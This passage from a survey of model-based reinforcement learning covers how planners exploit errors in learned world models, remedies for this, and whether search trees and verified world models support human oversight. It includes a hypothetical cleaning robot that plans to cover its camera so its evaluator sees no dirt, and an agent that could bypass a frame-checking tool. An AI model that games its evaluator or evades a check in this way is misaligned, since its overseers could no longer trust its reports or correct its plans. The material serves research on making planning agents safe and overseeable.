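For example, suppose the windows contain a single number, the recorded values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the added noise has the same spread. The best possible network then halves its input. It changes a value of 0.2 to 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.01α, and a value of 4 to 2, which gives a penalty of 4α.

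Boney and colleagues first tried this penalty on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task was to raise output from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below a safety limit. The dynamics model had learned from about half a million steps of operation. A gradient-based planner then adjusted a 300-step plan 10,000 times. Without the penalty, the plan changed the valve settings abruptly, its results in the simulator differed greatly from the model's predictions, and the pressure exceeded the limit. With the penalty, the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours, and output rose much faster than under the reactor's conventional controllers.

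The denoising penalty suits gradient-based planners because the difference g(x) − x points towards more familiar windows. CEM instead needs a score for how familiar each sample is, and the size of the difference can be misleading. If the recorded actions cluster around −1 and +1, the corrections towards the two clusters cancel at an action of 0, so the penalty is zero even though no recording contains such an action.

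To fix this, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, trained a network to give each transition an *energy*, a number that is low for transitions that are common in the recordings and high for rare ones. The planner maximises

Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − α · E(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here E is the energy. In the example with two clusters, the action of 0 would have a high energy.

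Both penalties improved planning on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. The dynamics models were PETS ensembles that had trained for 300 runs.

| Planner | Average return |
|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with denoising penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Gradient-based planner with denoising penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |
| CEM with energy penalty | 13,052 ± 2,814 |

The gradient-based planner failed completely without a penalty, because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. For CEM, the gain of about 2,000 is smaller than the spread of the results, and the denoising test used only three trained ensembles with five runs each. The energy penalty's advantage over the denoising penalty is far too small to show that it works better.

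A separate test used models that had trained for only five runs. Without a penalty, CEM found plans with high predicted rewards that the robot did not earn. Both penalties reduced the gap between predicted and actual rewards, and the energy penalty reduced it more.

Boney and colleagues found no such improvement with trained ensembles on three other tasks, Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher, which they describe as having few action dimensions. The accuracy of the model probably matters more than the number of dimensions. On Cartpole, the model was already very good after a few runs. The number of dimensions could also explain the Cartpole result, since an action there is a single number. But an action has seven numbers in Reacher and Pusher, more than the six in Half-cheetah, and the reactor planner exploited its model with only three valves.

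Ke, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future*, keep plans near the recorded data without a penalty. Their model generates both actions and observations from a sequence of hidden variables, and the planner chooses that sequence instead of choosing actions directly. It therefore considers only actions that the model generates, which tend to resemble the recorded ones. Ke and colleagues say this ensures that plans stay where the model is valid, but this is true only to the extent that the model has learned the recorded data correctly.

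### Planning with noisier or simpler policies

Arumugam and colleagues restricted the policies that the planner can choose from, without changing the predicted rewards. They tested a lower discount factor, as Jiang and colleagues did, and two other restrictions.

In one test, the planner looked for the best policy assuming that, at each step, a random action would replace the chosen one with probability ε. This lowers the expected reward of plans that depend on an exact sequence of actions. Suppose a model falsely predicts a reward of 15 for one sequence of ten actions and nothing for any other. With two possible actions and ε at 0.1, each step goes wrong 5% of the time, so all ten go right only 60% of the time. The plan's expected reward falls to about 9, below that of a plan that reliably earns 10 despite occasional mistakes.

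Arumugam and colleagues ran this test in random environments like those of Jiang and colleagues. A moderate ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the model received more data. The results were almost a mirror image of those for the discount factor. The two remedies may therefore work the same way, since random mistakes make distant states harder to predict and so reduce their influence on the plan.

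The restriction can also lead to a much worse policy. With γ at 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the maximum possible value is 10, and Arumugam and colleagues' bound allows a policy with an ε of 0.1 to be worth up to 5.3 less than the best policy.

Arumugam and colleagues also tested limiting the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander. They trained a dynamics model on 40,000 recorded runs, then trained policies inside the model. The policy network had a single layer of between 1 and 2,000 units. Larger networks kept earning more reward in the model, but beyond about 250 units they earned less in the real environment. This is direct evidence of exploitation, because the dynamics model stayed the same and only the capacity of the policy changed. However, they had to test the policies in the real environment to find the best size.

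### Short predictions and frequent replanning

A shorter plan avoids the errors the model would have made at later steps. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, the chance of at least one is about 5% over five steps and 63% over a hundred.

MBPO, a Dyna-style method by Janner and colleagues, trains its policy on short generated runs, as do the offline methods that Sims and colleagues studied. Starting these runs from many different real states lets it cover a long task without long predictions. Wang and colleagues object that short runs limit what the agent can gain from planning. Short runs also make the agent more dependent on its value function.

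Frequent replanning corrects the starting state of each search, but it can also increase the amount of optimization. Planners often initialize a new search with the previous plan. Boney and colleagues note that this gives the planner more iterations per action and makes exploitation worse. With a 20-step plan and five rounds of CEM at every step, an action can go through 100 rounds of optimization before the agent carries it out.

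### Carrying uncertainty through a search tree

Ordinary MCTS keeps no record of how reliable a branch's value is. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Whenever the search creates a node, it estimates the variance of the predicted reward and of the new state's value. It then passes these variances back up the path along with the value:

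Var[νₖ] = Var[rₖ] + γ² · Var[νₖ₊₁]

Here νₖ is the return the simulation predicts from step k onwards, and rₖ is the predicted reward at that step. The discount factor γ is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the reward and 2 for the value of the next state, and γ is 0.9, then the variance is 0.25 + 0.81 × 4 = 3.49 and the standard deviation is 1.87.

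For each branch, the search averages the standard deviations of all the simulations that passed through it. If 100 simulations each have a standard deviation of 1.87, the branch's standard deviation is also 1.87. The uncertainty of the average would fall to 0.19 if the simulations' errors were independent, but Oren and colleagues don't assume that, because the same model produces all the predictions.

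The selection rule uses the result by replacing a branch's value Q with

Q + β · σ

where σ is the branch's average standard deviation. A positive β sends the search towards uncertain branches and a negative β keeps it away from them. Suppose a familiar action has a value of 0.5 and a σ of 0.05, while an unfamiliar one has a value of 0.6 and a σ of 0.3. With β at 1, their scores are 0.55 and 0.90, so the unfamiliar action leads. With β at −1, the scores are 0.45 and 0.30, and the familiar action leads.

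Oren and colleagues tested only the search for uncertain branches. One experiment used AlphaZero's search, with rules that were given rather than learned, to write programs in a language with a single instruction. There were about a trillion possible states, and only a correct program earned a reward. On the harder of two tasks, the agent with uncertainty estimates found a correct program from far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero.

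The other experiment uses Deep Sea, a grid in which only one path leads to the large reward and each step along it carries a small penalty. Ordinary AlphaZero almost never found this path. A version of MuZero that estimated uncertainty without using the search solved a grid of size 40 in two of five runs and never solved one of size 50. MuZero with the new search learned the task from far fewer samples.

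These results show that a search tree can carry useful information about uncertainty, even with learned dynamics, but they are only indirect evidence about exploitation. Oren and colleagues propose a negative β for offline training and for reducing overestimation, but did not test it. Their MuZero experiments also left out the part of the theory that accounts for the predicted state becoming less certain as the search goes deeper.

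In simple environments, the search can estimate uncertainty by counting how often the agent has visited each state. For larger ones, Oren and colleagues use a network that learns to imitate a second network with fixed random parameters. It imitates poorly on inputs it has not trained on, so the size of the mismatch indicates how new an input is. A search that avoids uncertainty could still rely on a false prediction if the mismatch is small for an unfamiliar state.

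### Retraining on the planner's own plans

None of the remedies described so far corrects the model's errors. An agent that keeps acting can correct some of these errors by retraining its model on the results of its actions, as Boney and colleagues' agents did after every run in their learning experiments.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested how well this works for planners that follow gradients. They first measured how much each planner underestimated its final distance from the goal. On the navigation task PointMaze, the underestimate grew as the gradient-based planner revised its plans, but it was almost zero with CEM. This fits the results of Tian and colleagues, in which CEM lost none of its solved problems on that task.

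They then compared two ways of retraining the world model DINO-WM. In *online world modelling*, the planner searches for actions that lead from the start of a recorded run to its end. The simulator carries out the plan, and the model trains on what happened in the simulator.

*Adversarial world modelling* needs no simulator. For each recorded transition from latent state z to z′ under action a, it looks for the small changes to z and a that most increase the model's error. It then trains the model to predict z′ despite those changes:

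minimise the average of max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

Here f is the dynamics model, and the maximum is over all changes δ_z and δ_a up to a fixed size. Agrawal and colleagues approximate the worst change with a single gradient step. The target remains z′, even though a slightly different action would really lead to a slightly different state. Training this way therefore makes the model less sensitive to small changes, and performance can fall if the changes are too large.

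The table shows the percentage of problems solved by agents that replan.

| Task | Gradient-based, original model | Gradient-based, online | Gradient-based, adversarial | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Retraining on the planner's own results helped on PointMaze but made no difference on Push-T and Wall. Adversarial training helped on all four tasks, and the gradient-based planner needed about a tenth of CEM's computing time. It scored about as well as CEM on two other tasks, moving a rope and moving granular material.

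Agrawal and colleagues argue that small changes to a plan can change its predicted cost erratically, which creates many false low points where a gradient-based planner gets stuck. They conclude that missing data are not necessarily the cause of the gap. On Push-T, adversarial training made the cost vary more smoothly, while online training hardly changed its smoothness.

The result is a reason not to assume that new data will fix any exploited model, but it doesn't show that new data are useless. The online method recorded only finished plans, so the model got no data on the many intermediate plans the planner had rated. All the agents also replanned, and on Wall, replanning hides most of the damage from bad plans.

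### Avoiding uncertainty or seeking it

A penalty on uncertain or unfamiliar plans also keeps the agent from collecting the data that would make them familiar. Boney and colleagues' agent with the denoising penalty learned to run within a couple of attempts but stopped improving after about ten. PETS, which had no such penalty, learned more slowly but eventually did better. The agent with the energy penalty improved for longer, but PETS overtook it too.

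Even without a penalty, the agent learns mainly about plans that its model predicts will do well. If the model predicts too low a return for a good plan, the planner rejects it and the agent may never discover the mistake. Boney and colleagues therefore warn that a planner that optimizes very well can harm learning in the long run, and they recommend adding deliberate exploration.

COPlanner, the method by Wang and colleagues, avoids uncertainty when it trains the policy inside the model and seeks it when the agent acts in the real environment. In both cases, the policy suggests a few actions, and an ensemble predicts the next few steps after each one. The agent then picks the action with the highest

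Σ (predicted reward + α · disagreement)

In most of the tests, α was −2 inside the model and +1 in the real environment. Suppose action A has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 1, while action B has 9 and 3. Inside the model, A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and B scores 9 − 6 = 3, so the policy trains on the more reliable prediction. In the real environment, A scores 10 + 1 = 11 and B scores 9 + 3 = 12, so the agent tries B and the model learns what B does.

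Adding COPlanner to MBPO raised average performance by 16.9% on eight simulated control tasks and by 32.8% on four others. Adding it to DreamerV3, a leading Dyna-style agent, raised performance by 9.6% on eight tasks where the agent sees only images. The agents also needed less experience. MBPO took 100,000 steps in the real environment to reach a score of 700 on a walking task, and about 60,000 with COPlanner. COPlanner's planning adds computing time.

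Wang and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately on four tasks. Seeking uncertainty in the real environment, which helps correct the model, improved results on all four. Avoiding uncertainty inside the model, which steers the planner around the model's errors, helped less, and on a task with rare rewards, one of the eight training runs failed to learn an effective policy. Combining the two worked best.

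All of these tests took place in simulators, where a fall does no damage. A physical robot that seeks uncertainty has to carry out actions whose results its model predicts badly. Ibarz and colleagues describe robots that collected data unattended by pushing and grasping objects in a bin. The bin's tilted edges kept objects from falling out, and the robots could move only within it. Even with large amounts of this data, the planner still exploited errors in the model and the reward function, and it performed inconsistently. Ibarz and colleagues add that collecting data outside the laboratory, without such restrictions, raises further problems.

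## Does a search tree still support oversight when the rules are learned?

A search tree built on learned rules still shows which actions an agent compared and which values led to its choice. It is weaker evidence of what those actions would do, because its states are predictions that a reader often cannot check independently. If the learned rules are written as a readable program instead of a neural network, people can inspect them directly, but the program can pass all its tests and still lack a rule that decides games.

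### What the argument assumes

A policy network gives a probability for each action and no reason for it. A tree-searching planner leaves a record of the alternatives, their predicted results and their estimated values. A person who reads this record before the agent acts could stop a harmful plan or notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. This argument has four premises:

1. Each node shows a situation that would really arise if the actions leading to it took place.
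2. The actions listed at a node are possible there.
3. The tree determined the agent's action.
4. A person can understand the values in the tree.

| Premise | Given rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| The situations would really arise | True by construction | Needs evidence |
| The actions are possible | True by construction | In MuZero, true by construction only at the root |
| The tree determined the action | True, but the policy prior shaped the tree | True, but the policy prior shaped the tree |
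| A person can understand the values | False for most values from a network | False for most values from a network |

When the rules are learned, the first premise becomes a claim about the model's accuracy, which tends to fall as the search goes deeper and when actions are unfamiliar. A decoder can make the nodes readable, as in the Gomoku tree, but it doesn't make them accurate. Novelty scores were poor at identifying adversarial plans, so they are little help in finding the inaccurate nodes. In a board game, a person can check the tree by replaying the moves under the real rules, but the overseer of a robot arm can only compare it with a simulator or their own judgement.

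AlphaZero and MuZero choose their actions from the visit counts, so the third premise holds by construction. But the counts depend on the prior as well as the values. Suppose two actions both have a value of 0.5 but have priors of 0.9 and 0.1. Grill and colleagues' formula predicts that they will get about 90% and 10% of the visits. The tree shows no advantage for the first action, because the preference comes entirely from the policy network. The tree also doesn't show why the search never tried some action with a very low prior.

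The fourth premise is doubtful even with exact rules. A person can see why a line of play that ends in checkmate has a high value, but the value of a line that stops earlier is a network's estimate. KataGo's networks gave high win probabilities in positions that it was about to lose.

### Checking the tree by acting

An agent can test some of its predictions by acting and comparing the results with what it predicted. Each simulation adds about one predicted transition to the tree, but taking an action tests only one of them. In Atari, where MuZero runs 50 simulations per search, one action tests about 2% of the tree. With 800 simulations, as in Go, it tests about 0.1%. Playing for longer doesn't raise the share, because the agent runs a new search for every move.

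The tested transitions are also a biased sample, because the agent mostly takes actions that its search rated highly. This helps find overrated actions, which a planner tends to choose. It doesn't reveal good actions that the model underrates, because the agent may never try them.

If the model correctly predicts 300 of the agent's chosen transitions in a row, and its errors are independent, a person can be 95% confident that it mispredicts fewer than 1% of such transitions. This holds only while the agent and its environment stay the same, and it doesn't cover the branches the agent rejected.

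The overseer also can't check the model's prediction against the real outcome until the robot has acted. For example, a robot may have to carry a glass past a shelf, and its model predicts that the shorter route clears the shelf by a centimetre. The search tree shows a safe route, so the overseer approves it. If the model has overestimated the clearance by two centimetres, the overseer discovers the error only after the glass hits the shelf and breaks.

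It is unclear what to compare when checking MuZero's predictions, because a predicted latent state can differ from the encoding of the real position even when the predicted value is right. Rewards are easier to compare, but Go has none before the end of the game. The agent can compare the predicted value with its value estimate for the real position, but the same network produces both.

The comparison is simpler if the model predicts what the agent will see. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. The agent writes the rules it infers as a program, then uses the program to plan. When the agent carries out a plan, a separate tool compares each predicted frame with the real one and stops the plan at the first mismatch. If the third of 20 predictions is wrong, the agent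 loses three moves instead of 20. But the agent can bypass this tool because it also has direct access to the game.

### Explicit objectives

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) proposed an agent that plans with a learned world model. A cost module rates the predicted states. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, an actor module looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries out the first action. Some costs, such as one for wasting energy, are built in, and others depend on the task. In his slides, LeCun (2023) calls such systems "Objective-Driven AI".

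This design helps oversight by keeping the objective separate from the rest of the agent, so people can inspect it. But *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal, points out that every module except the actor and the built-in cost is a deep neural network. The cost module therefore rates states that a network has predicted. Slides by LeCun (2022) also describe a reactive mode, in which a policy module chooses an action directly. That mode need not produce a plan that people could inspect.

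Some AI safety researchers object to any agent that searches for the plan its own evaluator rates highest. Every evaluator misjudges some plans, and a more powerful search is more likely to find them. The objection applies even if the dynamics model is perfect. Suppose a cleaning robot rates plans by how little dirt appears in its predicted camera image. It could plan to cover the camera, and the image would show no dirt, as predicted, while the floor stayed dirty.

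A readable search tree helps in this case because a person can see the covered camera in the plan and reject the plan. But if the dynamics model wrongly predicts that dirt disappears when the robot drives over it, the tree shows a clean room, which is what the person wants to see. A person reading the tree is therefore more likely to notice a badly chosen objective than a badly learned model.

LeCun's design could fail in either way. Its cost function is differentiable, so the actor can follow gradients back through the world model to improve a plan. A similar gradient-based planner failed completely in Boney and colleagues' Half-cheetah test until they penalised unfamiliar plans.

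One reply to the objection is that an agent doesn't have to search all possible plans. It could draw a few from a generator trained on behaviour that worked well in the past and choose the best of those, so it would seldom encounter a plan its evaluator badly misjudges. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect, at least in short searches. The counterargument is that a highly capable agent will probably contain a general-purpose optimizer, which will find any easy way to raise its score.

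Smith and Winkler proposed a different remedy for the optimizer's curse. The decision maker starts with an expectation of what similar options are usually worth and discounts estimates far above it. This works if the expectation and the assumed size of the errors are right, but a wide search can again find plans for which they are wrong.

### Proofs about a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes moving the main check from the agent's reasoning to its world model, so the agent itself can remain unreadable. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the agent's outputs, and a verifier proves that the agent meets the specification in that model or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

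They sort world models by how much safety each kind would provide:

- Level 0: there is no explicit world model.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black box.
- Level 2: a learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to specific models made by humans.
- Level 3: human experts fully audit the causal models.
- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the world model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
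- Level 5: the specification has to hold in every possible world, so no world model is necessary.

A world model made of ordinary deep networks, like the one in LeCun's proposal, would be at Level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues write that people must be able to trust that the model is correct, so it should ideally be interpretable.

A proof is only as good as the model it refers to. In Lutter and colleagues' learned model, the humanoid floats in mid-air, so a verifier could have proved that it would not fall. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation that allows for errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

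(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The value of ε has to hold for the policy in question. An error rate measured on random behaviour may be far too low for a policy that a planner chose for its predicted results.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of their answers is that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow for a set of ways a person might behave, and the verifier then has to check the plan against each of them. This protects against exploitation if the set includes what really happens, because a plan that relies on a false prediction then fails the check. However, a larger set also rules out more good plans.

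Their second answer is that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, that would show that accurate world models are possible. But people might still be unable to read or verify such a model. MuZero, for example, plays Go extremely well using latent states that need not describe the board. The third answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a model that people can examine, but a Level 1 model leaves most of its assumptions hidden in a network.

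The proposal also partly answers the objection to agents that search for the highest rating. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing from optimizing further. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, a planner that takes the highest-rated plan almost never picks the only good one, which is worth 10. A planner that checks the plans in random order and stops at the first one rated 10 or more picks it 10% of the time. This is a large improvement, but most of the plans that meet the standard are still bad.

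### Learned rules written as programs

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that large language models could write world models as programs that people can read, though they expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Depending on how thoroughly people audited the programs, these world models could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4.

At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested the idea of program-writing on ten games, four of them new. Their method works as follows:

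1. The agent records five games, including the states, rewards and legal moves.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the recordings and the rules in plain English. It writes a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the next state and the rewards.
3. Each recorded transition becomes a set of tests that compare the program's output with the recording.
4. If a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the program. This continues until all tests pass or Gemini has used up its 500 attempts.
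5. MCTS plans with the finished program, running 1,000 simulations per move.

Lehrach and colleagues then measured each program's accuracy on 10,000 transitions from other games, in which some players moved at random and others used MCTS with the true rules. They also had the agent play against Gemini choosing moves directly, and against the same planner using the true rules. The table shows results for the five games without hidden information, averaged over playing first and second.

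| Game | Correct test predictions | Wins and losses against the planner with true rules | Wins against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 0% and 0% | 2.5%, the rest draws |
| Connect Four | 100% | 48.5% and 51.5% | 100% |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 62.5% and 37.5% | 91% |
| Chess variant (new) | 100% | 33.5% and 30% | 100%, nearly all by forfeit |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 7.5% and 92.5% | 100%, all by forfeit |

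A player forfeits by trying an illegal move or causing a program error, so the wins in backgammon and the chess variant are weak evidence of good planning. The comparison with the true rules is more informative, and there the program did about as well or better in four games. Its advantage in the larger tic-tac-toe may come from an extra value function that Gemini wrote for it.

Lehrach and colleagues write that neither planner clearly wins in any of these games, but their detailed figures show that the planner using the program lost more than 90% of its backgammon games. They don't explain the difference. The 0.07% of predictions that were wrong could have caused the losses, though such a planner can also lose for other reasons.

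Games with hidden information were harder, because the agent also needs a function that infers what it can't see. In a new card game, Hand of War, the program predicted 98% of test transitions correctly, yet the agent lost about 60% of its games against a player that moved at random. Illegal moves or crashes may account for some of those losses, since 50 of the agent's 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits. In gin rummy, the program was only 75% accurate after 500 attempts, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the true rules.

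*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares a program with a language model that predicts each next state directly. In a small test environment, planning with the program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the true rules. Choosing actions at random scored 3.8, and planning with the language model's predictions scored 0. The score of 0 overstates the harm from false predictions, because the planner treated any reply it couldn't read as "nothing changes" and looked only two steps ahead with the language model, rather than the three it used with the program.

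### A missing rule that the tests don't catch

A program that lacks a rule can still pass every test if the recordings never trigger that rule. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this by adding a rule to the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' paper. If a game reaches its limit of 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, whereas without the rule the game is a draw. The rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent planners.

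If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, the chance that N recorded games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

For r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is 36%. With 200 games, it falls to 0.6%.

To measure how much leaving out the new rule weakens play, Aguilar Martín gave a planner a hand-written program without that rule and played it against the same planner with the true rules. It scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win. A planner with the true rules scored 49.5% against a copy of itself, so leaving out the rule lowered the score by about nine percentage points. The program was still right about at least 98% of the states that its planner visited. He also had a language model write 20 programs from rules that left out the new rule. Nine passed all their tests, and these scored only 34.5%.

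Not all of this loss is exploitation. The program predicts a draw instead of a loss when a player reaches the limit with fewer pieces, so a planner can choose that outcome because it is overrated. But the program also underrates reaching the limit with more pieces, so the planner misses chances to win. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Adding examples of the rule didn't repair the programs. In one attempt, a language model received 54 real transitions that showed the rule and revised its program up to 12 times, but the program still lacked the rule. When the written rules stated it, the model implemented it on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín generated only one program for each kind of repair, so the consistent failure of added examples is more informative than any single result.

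Better tests can at least reveal the problem. In Beacon, a game that Aguilar Martín designed for this purpose, random players almost never reach the final round, but competent players always do. He wrote a program that infers the opponent's hidden type incorrectly in that round only. The program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with a game played by a competent planner exposed the error. That planner used the true rules, which are not available for most real tasks. Without them, the closest substitute is to let the agent act and then check the results.

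The problem did not appear in small games when the language model received the complete rules. The programs for these games either failed their tests or made no errors that Aguilar Martín could find in the states planners visited. For tic-tac-toe, he checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

### What a person can audit

A readable program lets a person check the rules once instead of checking every search tree. It can also make the states easier to follow. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle in which the program represents each button press as a rearrangement of tokens, and the planner searches over the tokens' positions instead of whole images.

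Some errors are easier to see in code than in a network. For example, a program could match the recordings by overwriting individual frames instead of modelling what causes them, and the checking tool in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) prints a warning when a program does this. *Tycho* (2026), which also describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, tests predictions of winning and losing separately, because a program may reproduce all the movement in a game and still misidentify the goal. A planner could exploit that mistake by heading for a false goal. *Tycho* notes that finding a route to the goal in the program shows only that the route is consistent with the learned rules.

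The auditor also needs to know what the rules should be. In Aguilar Martín's experiment, the written rules and the program were missing the same rule, so comparing them would not have revealed the omission. The language model Claude Sonnet had the same problem in a small follow-up test. In its reasoning, it discussed the recorded games that contradicted its program, but it kept the program's draw rule because that rule matched its instructions.
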